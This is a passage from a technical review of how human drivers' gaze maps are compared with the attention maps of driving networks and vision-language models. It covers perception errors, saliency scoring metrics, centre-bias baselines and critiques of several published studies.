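Experienced drivers' gaze is harder to interpret. Novices look around widely, while experts look mainly at the road ahead, probably because they take in more through peripheral vision. Vater and colleagues warn that a researcher could wrongly conclude from this that experts know less about hazards at the side of the road. Drivers also rely more on peripheral vision on a familiar route. A gaze map from a skilled driver on a familiar road may therefore leave out more of what the driver knew than a novice's map.

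Drivers do need to look directly at some things. In one simulator experiment in the review, participants could notice peripherally that a road sign had changed, but had to fixate it to tell what it had changed to. A driver who never fixated a sign therefore probably did not read it, though the same inference would be wrong for a lane marking.

### Looking without seeing

A driver can also look straight at something and fail to register it. *Gaze movements and spatial working memory in collision avoidance* describes trials in which one participant had to detect cars on a collision course at an intersection. The participant detected the dangerous car in one trial without any relevant fixation on it, and missed the dangerous car in another despite fixating it.

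Road-safety researchers call the second kind of failure "looked but failed to see" and use it to explain crashes in which a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle in plain view. Motorcycles are especially easy to miss because they are small and blend in with signposts, trees and road markings.

In *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) tested drivers at a crossroads in a simulator built around a complete car. In the last of their three studies, 45 drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. Each driver first made a series of crossings with one vehicle approaching from each side, at distances between 45 and 95 metres. The team used these crossings to estimate the distance at which that driver would pull out half the time. They then set the vehicles at that distance and stopped the simulation as soon as the driver began to pull out, and the driver had to say which vehicles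 were coming. Each driver took four of these tests, two with a pair of cars and two with a car and a motorcycle.

Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle that they had just pulled out in front of, and three failed to report a car. Eleven of the sixteen had fixated the motorcycle.

Robbins and colleagues suspect that some of those eleven drivers had seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it. They had looked at the unreported motorcycle about as often, and for about as long, as at one they reported in another trial. But after looking at the unreported one, they made more large head movements before pulling out (1.55 on average, compared with 0.64), and more time passed between their last look at it and pulling out (2.19 seconds, compared with 1.03).

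This evidence for forgetting is suggestive at best because it comes from only eleven drivers. The team counted looks as short as 60 milliseconds. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2023) reports that most fixations last 100 to 600 milliseconds, so a few of the looks may have been too short for drivers to take anything in. Drivers who had not registered the motorcycle might also have kept searching, which would explain the extra head movements. Robbins and colleagues reply that drivers typically looked at the motorcycle, then at the car on the other side, then at the road ahead, as anyone crossing would. Under either explanation, the gaze record contains a fixation on a motorcycle that the driver apparently did not take into account.

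The timings also affect which maps the engineer should compare. Even in the trials where drivers reported the motorcycle, they had last looked at it about a second before pulling out. A DR(eye)VE map covers a one-second window, so one centred on the moment of pulling out would often leave out the motorcycle. To find the look that informed the decision, she needs the maps from a second or two earlier.

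### Adverts and empty roads

Drivers sometimes look at things that have nothing to do with driving. Digital billboards distract them with bright colours and movement, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that policies limit the number of billboards along a road and how often their images change. BDD-A pools the gaze of several viewers, but this does little to filter out looks at billboards, because they are designed to attract everyone's attention.

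Brightness may also draw gaze to things that matter. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving* concludes that the task probably guided drivers' gaze at intersections. Elsewhere, they may have looked at other cars partly because headlamps and tail lights stand out in the dark. If so, a fixation on the car ahead is weaker evidence that the driver was using it to make a decision.

Drivers have to check a side road even when it is empty. The driver's checks at the three-way junction that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined would appear on a gaze map as bright patches on empty road, much like idle glances.

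The network map may not help either. An empty stretch of road still looks empty when blurred, so the network's output may hardly change. A map made by blurring would then be dark there even if the network would have waited for an approaching car. To find out whether it would wait, the engineer has to put a car on the road and run the network again.

### Estimating what the driver knows

Many of these difficulties arise because a gaze map records where the eyes point at one moment, while a driver acts on knowledge built up over several seconds. Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues try to estimate that knowledge in *MAAD*, where they define "attended awareness" as the parts of a scene that a person has attended to recently and is probably still aware of.

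Their model takes road video and a noisy record of someone's gaze. It produces a cleaned-up estimate of where the person is looking and a second map, $M_A$, which gives the person's estimated awareness of each point on a scale from 0 to 1. No instrument can record awareness directly, so the team built their assumptions about it into the training as penalties. The model incurs a penalty if awareness is low where the person is looking, if it fails to move with a moving object, or if its total over the image changes much from frame to frame. The last of these reflects the idea that a person's capacity for attention is limited. Another penalty makes awareness fade:

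$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DEC}} = \sum_{x,t}\big((1-\epsilon)\,M_A(x,t) - M_A(x,t+1)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when awareness at every point *x* falls by the fraction ε from one frame to the next. The model runs at five frames a second, so if ε were 0.05 and nothing else affected the map, a motorcycle that the driver fixated 2.2 seconds ago would still have an awareness value of about 0.57. A map of current gaze would no longer show it.

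To gather MAAD's training data, the team asked laboratory viewers to watch as if they were safety drivers supervising an autonomous car. Other people then used where each viewer had looked to judge how aware that viewer was of particular places in the scene.

An awareness map is more useful to the engineer than a gaze map in one respect, because it still shows a pedestrian the driver glanced at two seconds ago. But Gopinath and colleagues assume that people tend to become aware of what they look at, and the eleven drivers who fixated a motorcycle but failed to report it count against that assumption. The human judges also worked from gaze, so they too could wrongly infer that a driver was aware of something. The team also left out peripheral awareness because they reasoned that hazards strongly attract fixations. The map would therefore still omit lane edges that a driver uses without looking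 at them.

### When a network may rightly differ

A person has to choose where to look because only the fovea gives sharp vision. A driving network receives the whole image at once, and attending to a pedestrian does not blur the traffic light. Li notes that autonomous vehicles also have cameras facing in every direction, whereas a driver has to turn to see what is alongside.

A network can therefore respond to dozens of places in a single frame, while a driver can fixate on only a few in a second. Some networks also have less memory than a driver. PilotNet receives one frame at a time, so it would have to detect a pedestrian again in each frame, even when a driver needed only one glance.

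Because of these differences, it can be reasonable for a network to respond to things a driver did not look at, but ignoring something the driver had to look at to act safely is much harder to justify. The engineer can use this distinction to sort disagreements between the gaze and the network map, provided that the gaze was recorded in the right place and the map accurately shows what the network responds to.

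| Disagreement | Is it a warning? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers look at a pedestrian in the car's path, and the network map is dark there | Yes | She matters to the decision however the driver or network sees her |
| Drivers look at a vehicle they must give way to, and the network map is dark there | Yes | The network may pull out in front of it |
| Drivers look at a stop sign, and the network map is dark there | Yes, unless the network has another source for the rule, such as a map | The sign changes what the car should do |
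| The network map is bright on lane edges that drivers never fixate | No | Drivers steer by them too, using peripheral vision |
| The network map stays bright on a pedestrian whom the driver glanced at once | No | The driver can keep track of her without looking again |
| The network responds to a car in a side camera that the driver did not look at | No | The network doesn't have to turn its head |
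| Drivers look at an advert, and the network map is dark there | No | The advert has no bearing on the driving |
| Drivers check an empty side road, and the network map is dark there | Unclear | The network may still respond if a car appears |
| The network map is bright on a building or a patch of sky that drivers ignore | Possibly | It may be a misleading cue, and peripheral vision is an unlikely explanation for the drivers' lack of interest |

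Drivers may look at a pedestrian walking along the far pavement and do nothing, and a network that gives her little weight may be right. Giving her little weight is a much stronger warning sign if she is stepping off the kerb.

The list also covers only disagreements. Five of the drivers who pulled out in front of a motorcycle had never fixated on it. If the engineer's network ignored the motorcycle too, its map could closely match theirs, and she would see no reason in the comparison to look further.

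## How agreement between two maps is scored

The engineer now has two maps of the same crossing, one showing where people looked and one showing what her network responded to, and she needs to measure how alike they are. Researchers take metrics for this from work on saliency, the prediction of where people will look in a picture. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight of these metrics and found that they rank the same models differently, so the choice of metric can affect which map scores best.

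### One frame on a strip of five cells

A real map has thousands of pixels, but five cells in a row are enough to show how the scores work. Suppose a pedestrian is in cell 1, at the left, and the road runs ahead in cell 3. The values in each map add up to one:

- The gaze map *G* is (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), so people mostly looked at the pedestrian.
- The centre map is (0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.05). It is the same in every frame and reflects only the fact that drivers usually look at the road ahead.
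- The network map is (0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10).
- An even map, with 0.20 in every cell, carries no information at all.

Pearson's correlation coefficient (CC) measures whether a map *M* rises above its own average in the same cells as the gaze map:

$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)^2\,\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient (CC) runs from −1 to 1. The network map scores 0.82 and the centre map −0.25. CC stays the same if the two maps are swapped, so it doesn't distinguish a bright patch that nobody looked at from a dark patch that everybody looked at. It also ignores overall brightness and contrast.

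Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) treats both maps as probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,M) = \sum_i G_i \ln\frac{G_i}{M_i}$$

A Kullback-Leibler divergence of zero means the two maps match perfectly, and the score has no upper limit. Each cell's term is multiplied by the share of human gaze in that cell, so the pedestrian's cell, with 0.70 of the gaze, affects the score most. The centre map puts only 0.05 there, which adds 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.05), or 1.85, to its score. The other cells bring its total down to 1.62. The network map is a closer match, with a score of 0.21.

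KL suits the engineer's purpose better than CC in one respect. A network map that is dark on a pedestrian in the car's path is a warning, while extra brightness on lane edges usually isn't. KL penalises the first heavily, but it penalises extra brightness only to the extent that this leaves less brightness where people looked.

KL also penalises confident mistakes heavily. The even map scores 0.60, much better than the centre map, because it spreads its weight equally over all the cells. A map with a zero where someone looked would have an infinite KL, so programmers add a tiny constant to the formula. If a map had a zero on the pedestrian, that cell alone would add about 11 to the KL with a constant of 10⁻⁷, but about 4.6 with 10⁻³. KL values from different software may therefore not be comparable.

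Cosine similarity resembles CC, but without subtracting the averages:

$$\cos(G,M) = \frac{\sum_i G_i M_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i G_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i M_i^2}}$$

Map values are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below zero, and any faint background the maps share raises it. The even map scores 0.62 here, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement.

The next two metrics use the fixations themselves instead of the smoothed gaze map. Suppose the driver made one fixation, on the pedestrian. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) gives the map's value at each of the *F* fixations in standard deviations above the map's average:

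$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\frac{M(x_f)-\mu_M}{\sigma_M}$$

The network map has an NSS of 1.58 and the centre map has an NSS of −0.60. NSS is higher when a map has a sharp peak where the driver looked, and lower when the map is also bright elsewhere.

AUC stands for the area under a curve. To draw the curve, an analyst lowers a threshold through the map's values and plots the share of fixated pixels above it against the share of other pixels above it. The area equals the chance that a fixated pixel is brighter than an unfixated one, with ties counting half:

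$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(M_{\text{fixated}} > M_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(M_{\text{fixated}} = M_{\text{other}})$$

AUC-Judd, the common version, counts every unfixated pixel as "other". A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so the network map scores a perfect 1 even though it puts 0.30 on the road ahead. A map with 0.21 on the pedestrian and slightly less in every other cell would also score 1.

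Intersection over union (IoU) first reduces each map to the set of cells above a cut-off. If *A* and *B* are the two sets, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

With the threshold at half of each map's peak, the gaze map keeps cell 1 and the network map keeps cells 1 and 3, so the IoU is 0.5. The IoU is 0.2 with the threshold at a fifth of the peak, and 1 with it at four fifths. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and it ignores differences in brightness among the cells that remain.

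Many papers also report histogram similarity (SIM), which adds up the smaller of the two values in each cell.

| Metric | Perfect score | Network map | Centre map | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 0.82 | −0.25 | Undefined |
| KL | 0 | 0.21 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| NSS | No fixed maximum | 1.58 | −0.60 | Undefined |
| AUC | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| IoU at half the peak | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
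| SIM | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Some of these metrics largely duplicate each other. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) describes an earlier comparison in which KL and shuffled AUC behaved least like the other metrics, while AUC, CC, NSS and SIM behaved more alike. Reporting KL with CC is therefore more informative than reporting CC with SIM.

### How the drawing of a map changes its score

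A gaze predictor is trained to produce probabilities, but a network map made from gradients or activations has no natural scale, so the analyst has to choose one. Suppose the engineer squares every value in her network map to make the bright areas stand out, then rescales the map to add up to one. KL improves from 0.21 to 0.16 and CC from 0.82 to 0.88, although the network hasn't changed. AUC stays the same because squaring doesn't change the order of the values.

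The width of the spots in the gaze map has a larger effect. Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained and tested their gaze predictor, SCOUT, on several collections. It had a CC of 0.63 and an NSS of 3.89 on DR(eye)VE, compared with a CC of 0.81 and an NSS of 0.27 on LBW. They think the most likely reason for both differences is that LBW's maps have one very broad spot per frame, which even an imprecise prediction overlaps well. Scores from different collections are therefore not comparable.

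Missing data can also rule out a metric. Xia and colleagues could not calculate NSS or AUC for DR(eye)VE because they had only the smoothed maps. Blinks and saccades leave some frames with a blank gaze map. *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* warns that blank maps may cause problems for some metrics. Calculating CC for a blank map, for example, would require dividing by zero.

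### A map that never moves

Researchers usually report the average score over thousands of frames, most of them uneventful. Suppose a drive has 100 frames, and in 90 of them people watch the road ahead and their gaze map is identical to the centre map. The network map in those 90 frames is (0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.30), because the network also responds to parked cars on the right. The other 10 frames are identical to the pedestrian frame above.

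On the routine frames, the centre map has a perfect KL of 0 and the network map has 0.27. Averaged over all 100 frames, the centre map scores better on both KL (0.16 to 0.26) and CC (0.88 to 0.76), even though it misses the pedestrian in all ten critical frames and the network map is brightest on her in every one. The centre map would stay ahead on KL until about 16 of the 100 frames were critical, and on CC until about 19 were.

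In *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver*, Palazzi, Solera and colleagues (2016) trained two gaze predictors on DR(eye)VE and compared them with a fixed map, the average of all the gaze maps in the training set. The fixed map beat the simpler predictor, with a CC of 0.48 against 0.44 and a KL of 1.65 against 1.73. On frames where the driver looked somewhere unusual, the fixed map's CC fell to 0.17, below the 0.22 of a plain round blur in the middle of the image. The team explained that a confident wrong prediction scores worse than a vague one.

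Some predictors learn little more than centre bias. Palazzi and colleagues tested one, RMDN, whose output stayed close to the average training map whatever was happening on the road. The output had a KL divergence of only 0.11 from that map, compared with 1.77 from the drivers' gaze.

Several teams have changed their training to keep models from simply predicting the centre of the image. Palazzi and colleagues also trained their predictor on random crops covering less than a quarter of the image, so that the gaze was no longer always in the middle. Xia and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random units during training, because without it their model easily ended up predicting a small spot at the centre. Ke and colleagues gave errors at the edges of the image up to 15 times the weight of errors where gaze is most common.

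A driving network's map may be bright in the middle even if the network was never trained on gaze, because the road ahead matters for steering. Agreement with human gaze in that region is still weak evidence about whether the network attends to a pedestrian.

### Scoring the unusual frames separately

DR(eye)VE and BDD-A each keep routine frames from hiding the results on other frames. DR(eye)VE reports separate results for "acting" frames, which annotators picked by hand from the frames whose gaze maps had a CC below 0.3 with the average map for the drive.

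Xia and colleagues used a training method they call human-weighted sampling, which sets how often the model sees each frame according to the KL divergence between that frame's gaze map and the average map for its clip. Frames with a KL divergence below 1 got a low, constant weight, so the model still saw them occasionally. Between 1 and 3, frames with rarer values got more weight. Above 3, the weight stayed constant to keep the model from overfitting to a few extreme frames. The team also limited the weight of frames in the first second and last half-second of each clip, when the break between clips might have distracted the viewers.

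Sampling of this kind affects what a model learns but not how its test scores are averaged. Xia and colleagues therefore also reported scores for just the frames with a KL above 2.

| Test frames | Average map: CC | Average map: KL | Trained predictor: CC | Trained predictor: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE, all | 0.51 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 1.40 |
| DR(eye)VE, "acting" | 0.22 | 2.35 | 0.41 | 1.80 |
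| BDD-A, all | 0.46 | 1.50 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| BDD-A, KL above 2 | 0.36 | 1.87 | 0.44 | 1.67 |

On DR(eye)VE, the predictor's correlation (CC) with human gaze is only 0.05 higher than the average map's over all frames, but 0.19 higher on the "acting" frames. On BDD-A, the gap is slightly smaller on the unusual frames. BDD-A's clips are busier, so the average map matches gaze less well even over all frames.

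Human-weighted sampling made only a modest difference. On the unusual frames it raised CC from 0.41 to 0.44 and lowered KL from 1.71 to 1.67, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both. Counting objects shows more clearly what the model had learned. The viewers had looked at 33% of the pedestrians that an object detector found. They had looked at 48% of the pedestrians the model highlighted (interval 42% to 55%), so the model was doing more than detecting pedestrians.

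Both methods treat a frame as important when people look away from the usual place, so they can miss dangerous frames. If a pedestrian steps out directly in front of the car, she is already in the middle of the image, where drivers usually look. Their gaze hardly moves, and the frame counts as routine. The same is true when the car ahead brakes. To catch these cases, an engineer would have to select frames by what happened on the road.

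### A floor and a ceiling

To interpret a driving network's CC, an engineer needs the scores of the average map and a gaze predictor, calculated on the same frames. On the BDD-A test frames, the average map scores 0.46 and the predictor of Xia and colleagues scores 0.59. A network that scores 0.50 on those frames is less than a third of the way from the average map to the predictor.

The average gaze map is the obvious baseline, but its score changes with conditions. In DR(eye)VE, its KL was 1.53 in rain and 1.75 in sunshine, and Palazzi and colleagues suggest that rain keeps drivers' eyes on the road. A network tested mostly in rain would therefore need a lower KL to show the same skill.

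Information gain compares a map with the average map, which is the same for every frame. At each pixel, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the map's value to the average map's value, and weights the result by the gaze there. A positive score means that the map predicts gaze better than the average map does. The DR(eye)VE predictor was barely better than the average map over all test frames, with a score of 0.04, but it scored 0.51 on the "acting" frames.

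The engineer also needs a baseline for the method that made her network's map. She can use the same method to make maps from an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, and score those against gaze. If they agree with gaze almost as well as the trained network's maps do, most of the agreement comes from the image and the mapping method rather than from training.

Researchers can estimate the highest score to expect from a model by testing how well some people's gaze predicts another person's. *Actions in the Eye* (2013) did this with clips from Hollywood films and found an AUC of 0.948. When the other people's gaze came from a randomly chosen different video, the AUC was still 0.723. About half of the apparent agreement above chance (0.5) therefore came from habits such as looking at the middle of the screen. The figures for driving may differ. The same test is possible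 on BDD-A, which has enough viewers per clip, but not on DR(eye)VE, which has only one driver per drive.

Where gaze was recorded from only one driver, the best gaze predictor's score can serve as a practical ceiling. The highest recent scores come from *FocusDrive*, whose predictor reached a CC of 0.64 on ordinary driving (DR(eye)VE and LBW), 0.67 on safety-critical scenes (BDD-A) and 0.52 on accidents (DADA-2000). Its KL was 1.14, 0.96 and 1.56 respectively. The predictor of Ke and colleagues had the second-highest CC on all three, at 0.61, 0.62 and 0.47. Scores may be best on the safety-critical scenes because BDD-A averages several viewers, which makes its maps more regular than one driver's gaze. AUC-Judd for *FocusDrive* stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 throughout, so it barely reflected the weaker performance on accidents.

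People's judgements offer another kind of ceiling. In a test by Xia and colleagues, 20 participants saw the viewers' gaze map and the model's map for the same clip and chose the one closer to where a good driver would look. They picked the model's map in 41% of trials, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. In an earlier test by the same team, participants compared the actual driver's gaze with the same kind of viewers' map, recorded in the laboratory, and picked the driver's gaze in only 29% of trials. This suggests that a model's prediction can look more convincing than a real driver's gaze. In their 2021 review, Kotseruba and Tsotsos object that such preferences are hard to interpret because nothing ties them to safety or driving performance.

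The highest agreement reached is lower when the driver turns or has to give way. Kotseruba and Tsotsos reported the KL divergence of several predictors by situation. The table shows the results for SCOUT, in a version that receives no information about the driver's task, and for ViNet, a general video saliency model that they trained on driving data.

| Situation (KL, lower is better) | SCOUT, DR(eye)VE | ViNet, DR(eye)VE | SCOUT, BDD-A | ViNet, BDD-A |
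|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Holding speed and lane | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Turning or changing lane at steady speed | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Junction without signals, driver has priority | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Junction without signals, driver gives way | 3.11 | 2.59 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

On DR(eye)VE, SCOUT has the better average score, but ViNet predicts gaze better when drivers give way, including at signalled junctions, roundabouts and slip roads. An engineer who used the average to choose which model sets the ceiling for agreement would pick the weaker predictor for these manoeuvres.

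The differences may be smaller on BDD-A because its viewers' gaze is easier to predict. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that these viewers, who watched in a laboratory, kept looking near the centre at junctions. On DR(eye)VE, the gaze comes from drivers who had to pull out, and even a model trained to predict it does badly. If the engineer's network also scores badly there, she can't tell from the score alone whether it overlooked the approaching traffic or the driver was looking at something outside the picture.

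## Comparisons with networks never trained on gaze

If a network never trained on gaze data matches a driver's gaze, something other than gaze training must explain the match. Ideally, the match occurs because driving requires the network and the driver to respond to the same things. There is little research on this in driving networks. One 2021 study used a network that had learned a driving task, but most later work compares vision-language models with people viewing photographs.

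### Relevance maps and driver gaze

Hwu and colleagues built their network from VGG16, a standard image-recognition network. They replaced its output layer with a small new one that estimates steering and speed from a single frame. They had no true steering or speed values from DR(eye)VE to train on, so they estimated them from how the camera turned and moved between video frames.

They then made relevance maps for three versions of the network. The first had all random weights. The second used VGG16 weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the new layer was still random. For the third, they trained the new layer on driving and left VGG16 unchanged. They also scored maps from DeepGaze II, the general gaze predictor, and from spectral residual, a formula that needs no training and marks the parts of an image with unusual patterns of detail.

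Hwu and colleagues predicted that maps would match gaze better when the method that produced them was more closely tied to driving. They also expected the driving-related maps to do relatively better when the driver was attentive, because an inattentive driver looks at whatever stands out. They tested both predictions on 56,266 frames.

| Map | Median cosine similarity to gaze | Cosine when attentive ÷ when inattentive | Median "Spearman correlation" |
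|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.0062 | 0.96 | 1,222 |
| Network with random weights | 0.0091 | 0.95 | 1,023 |
| Network after ImageNet training | 0.0111 | 0.97 | 802 |
| Network after driving training | 0.0133 | 1.03 | 857 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.0133 | 0.93 | 1,578 |

The cosine scores fit both predictions. The driving network's map agreed more with gaze after each stage of training, until it matched gaze as well as the map from a model built to predict gaze. It was also the only map that agreed better with attentive drivers than with inattentive ones.

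The maps also looked promising. In one frame, the car is waiting at a junction and the driver is looking at a traffic light, which is bright in the driving network's map and almost invisible in the ImageNet version's. For a motorway scene, subtracting the ImageNet map from the driving map left mainly the lane markings and road edges. Hwu and colleagues also ran an object detector over the frames and measured how much of each map fell on each kind of object. Training on driving shifted the maps towards traffic lights and vehicles, but did not give the same emphasis to pedestrians, bicycles and stop signs. The team attributes this to these objects often being off to the side and affecting the driving only when they are in the car's path. That may be right for ordinary traffic, but the engineer is asking about a pedestrian who steps into the car's path, and DR(eye)VE has few such moments.

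### Problems with the scores

The values in the last column of the table cannot be correlations. Spearman's correlation is computed from the ranks of the values in each map and always lies between −1 and 1, but Hwu and colleagues report values from about 800 to 1,600 without explaining the scale. The random network has a higher value than both trained versions, though it is unclear what the values measure. Hwu and colleagues suggest that ranks suit their relevance maps badly because the maps consist of diffuse outlines, while gaze is concentrated in one spot. That could explain a low correlation, but it could not explain a value of 857.

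The cosine scores are suspiciously low as well. An even map makes a useful check. Palazzi and colleagues drew each gaze point in DR(eye)VE as a round spot with a variance σ² of 200, in a frame of *N* = 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. The cosine similarity between one such spot and an even map is

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{4\pi\sigma^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{4\pi\times 200}{1920\times 1080}} \approx 0.035$$

A gaze map with several spots would score even higher against the even map, which is just a plain grey image. If Hwu and colleagues compared full-size maps, as they describe, a grey image would have beaten all five of their methods. It is hard to believe that DeepGaze II did worse than a grey image, so the calculation may contain an error or a step the paper leaves out.

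Cosine similarity also gives higher scores to smooth maps than to grainy ones, even when neither is related to gaze. Some of the rise from 0.0091 to 0.0133 could therefore come from a change in the texture of the relevance maps. The random network reached 69% of the driving network's score, and Hwu and colleagues did not score an average gaze map, so it is unclear how much of the rest comes from centre bias. They report statistically significant findings (p < 0.005), but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent evidence.

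### How little of the network learned to drive

The new layer has 1,026 parameters, while the VGG16 part has 14.7 million, which driving training left unchanged. The new layer receives only the average of each of VGG16's 512 final feature maps over the whole image, so most of the information about where things are is lost. It can learn that features typical of traffic lights matter for speed, but it has no direct way to learn that the light over the car's own lane matters more than the one over the next lane.

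This also affects the comparison between the second and third versions, which use the same VGG16 features. The second passes them through random output weights, which Hwu and colleagues suspect add noise to its maps. The improvement from 0.0111 to 0.0133 therefore shows the effect of replacing 1,026 random numbers with trained ones, not the difference between a network that recognises objects and one that drives.

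Hwu and colleagues shuffled all the frames and used 80% for training. DR(eye)VE has 25 frames per second, so almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. This overlap wouldn't directly raise agreement with gaze, because the network never received gaze, but the maps may look different on a road the network hasn't seen. Hwu and colleagues also don't report how accurately the network predicted steering and speed, so the engineer can't tell whether it had learned the task, and therefore whether the maps show the task's effect.

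The traffic light and the lane markings are still suggestive evidence that even a little training on driving can shift a network's map towards things drivers use, but the scores add little support for this.

### No comparison with a current driving network

The obvious next step is to repeat the test with a current end-to-end planner or a driving vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces driving actions. Two searches of preprints found no study comparing drivers' gaze with the internal maps of either, though one may exist in a journal or inside a company. Ke and colleagues cite a gaze study built around a "vision-language-action loop", but they list it among methods for predicting and explaining where drivers look.

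The study by Hwu and colleagues is therefore still the closest match to the engineer's case, although her network probably has little in common with theirs. A current planner uses more than a single frame as input, and training it to drive can change all of its layers.

### Asking a model where people look

Researchers have recently obtained maps from vision-language models in two ways. Some ask the model in words where people would look and turn its answer into a map. Others read the model's attention weights while it carries out a task. If the engineer's car ran on such a model, she could ask it where a driver would look, but the answer would only predict where drivers look, as a gaze predictor does, and would not explain why the car braked.

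In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) compared the gaze of ten students with the output of four vision-language models. The students wore eye-tracking glasses and viewed 33 pictures of streets, corridors, public spaces and parks for ten seconds each. They expected to choose their most and least liked pictures afterwards, so they had no particular reason to look for danger. GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Claude received the same pictures, and each returned a list of weighted points, which Wang and Vallejo drew as discs and blurred into a map.

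| Model | CC | NSS | KL | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.51 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 0.82 |
| Claude | 0.43 | 0.83 | 2.35 | 0.78 |

Gemini Pro has the best score on three metrics and the worst on KL, which heavily penalises a map for having low values where people looked. For GPT-4o, CC ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the 33 pictures, and the model did best where the risky object occupied one clear spot.

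Wang and Vallejo's prompt tells the model to predict where many people would look during ten seconds of free viewing. It does not ask about risk, although they call the results risk heatmaps. It lists what to weight most heavily (faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and text) and asks for a mild centre bias. This gave the models a short summary of what attracts people's eyes, so the scores partly measure how well they could find the listed things. Wang and Vallejo compare the scores only with chance, which a fixed blur in the middle of the picture would usually beat too. They suggest that GPT-4o may have picked up the human tendency to notice threats, but they accept that testing this would require risky and harmless versions of the same scene.

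Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors*, got much higher scores on driving scenes. On their benchmark of 1,423 frames, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the human gaze map with a CC of 0.91 and a KL of 0.13, whereas the best specialised predictor reached a CC of only 0.67 on BDD-A. However, Wu and colleagues gave each model the gaze maps of the five preceding frames, and each ground-truth map pools gaze from six consecutive frames. Successive maps must therefore be very similar, and a model could score well by returning the last one almost unchanged. Even with the preceding maps, GPT-4o reached a CC of only 0.67.

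A model can also describe drivers' gaze in sentences. *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports that a small amount of human guidance improves these descriptions. The work is intended for monitoring drivers, which requires predictions about people.

### Reading a model's attention weights

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, read the weights instead. They trained four small models to caption photographs. Each combined one of two image encoders (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) with one of two text decoders (a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that builds a sentence one word at a time from a running memory). All four were trained on the same data, which included no gaze data.

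The team compared the models' attention on 200 photographs with the fixations of 49 people, 22 of whom described the whole scene and 27 of whom described what one person in the picture was paying attention to. They scored each model by the Spearman correlation between its attention map and each viewer's fixation map, expressed as a percentage of the average correlation between two viewers. That average was only 0.25 for describing the scene and 0.27 for describing the person's attention, because people differ a great deal in where they look in the same picture.

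The best model reached 89% of the ceiling in both tasks. In the description task, a centre map, the average of everyone's fixations on the other 199 pictures, reached 94% without using the picture being scored. Christian and colleagues therefore recalculated every score, and the ceiling, with the centre map's contribution removed.

| Map | Describing the scene: raw | Describing the scene: centre removed | Social task: raw | Social task: centre removed |
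|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D, a large pretrained model | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Centre map | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Spectral residual | 77% | 72% | 68% | 60% |
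| Outlines of the people in the picture | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

All four trained models still agreed with gaze more than the centre map could explain. But in the description task the correction changed their order, and spectral residual, which involves no training, scored higher than all four. In the social task, a map that simply marked the people in the picture beat every model. An engineer whose network's map agrees with gaze therefore cannot credit its driving training until she has ruled out such simple explanations. Hwu and colleagues did compare their driving network with spectral residual, and the network scored higher, though the score may be faulty.

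The two LSTM models had the best raw scores of the four, but their maps were almost flat. They spread their attention over about 195 of the 196 image patches, while the viewers' gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values, so tiny differences between patches were enough for a high score. Christian and colleagues add that a spread-out map may also score higher because it covers the places people look when first exploring a picture. The LSTM models' maps also changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did.

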